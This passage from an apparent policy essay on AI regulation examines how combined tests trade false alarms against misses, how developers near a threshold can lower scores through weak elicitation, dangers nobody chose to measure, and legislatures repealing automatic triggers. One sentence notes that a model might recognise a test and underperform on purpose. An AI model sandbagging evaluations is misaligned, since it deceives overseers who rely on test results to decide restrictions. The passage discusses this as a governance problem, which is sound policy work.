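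A second test also shows why more serious steps should require stronger proof. Suppose two tests each give a false alarm in 10% of safe cases and miss 20% of real dangers, and their errors are independent. If the government acts when either test is positive, it misses only 4% of real dangers but raises a false alarm in 19% of safe cases. That rule suits a demand for reports. If it acts only when both are positive, false alarms fall to 1% and misses rise to 36%, which may be tolerable for a restriction as long as the reports and the staff are already in place.

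### Gaming and blind spots

An indicator tends to become less reliable once money depends on it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which AI companies choose their investments partly based on test scores. In the simulation, keeping the tests private narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction for most tests but widened it for a few. The simulation is meant to suggest hypotheses, not to forecast, and it models companies that want high scores.

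A safety trigger reverses the incentive, because a developer near a threshold benefits from a low score. It can get one without cheating, by making little effort to draw out what the model can do. In its update log, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests in the policy's first year had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step, though it thought the effect was small. A rule should therefore specify how much effort testers must make, and government testers should have the same access as the company's own. These measures would not catch a model that recognises a test and underperforms on purpose, which is a reason to keep some triggers tied to events outside the laboratory.

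The danger may also be one that nobody chose to measure. Williams and Freund noted that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer mentioned cyber operations, which had only ever been a capability under assessment. Six weeks later, the company announced Mythos Preview and withheld it because of its hacking ability. The company relied on judgment because the policy had no cyber threshold. A general measure such as pretraining loss is a poor basis for a ban, but it is good enough to trigger more testing and a search for abilities that nobody has listed.

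### Legislatures that override themselves

A parliament can repeal any trigger it enacts. In 1997 the US Congress tied doctors' fees under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to a formula that cut them automatically when spending exceeded a target. Congress allowed one cut in 2002, blocked or reversed every later one, and abolished the formula in 2015. Each cut would hurt an organised profession immediately, and Congress could postpone it a year at a time.

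Closing military bases went better. An independent commission drew up a list, and the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list. Members could not vote to spare individual bases. Congress never rejected a list in the five rounds between 1988 and 2005, although almost every base had a member who wanted to save it.

An AI law could copy this by putting all the steps in one schedule that takes effect unless the legislature votes to stop it. The FRONTIER Act already lets officials adjust a threshold, but a schedule would also specify what happens when a model crosses one. The reporting and hiring steps would probably survive, since they cost companies little. The restriction would face the same pressure as the doctors' fees, and the legislature could still suspend it, but only by a public vote while the reading was above the trigger.
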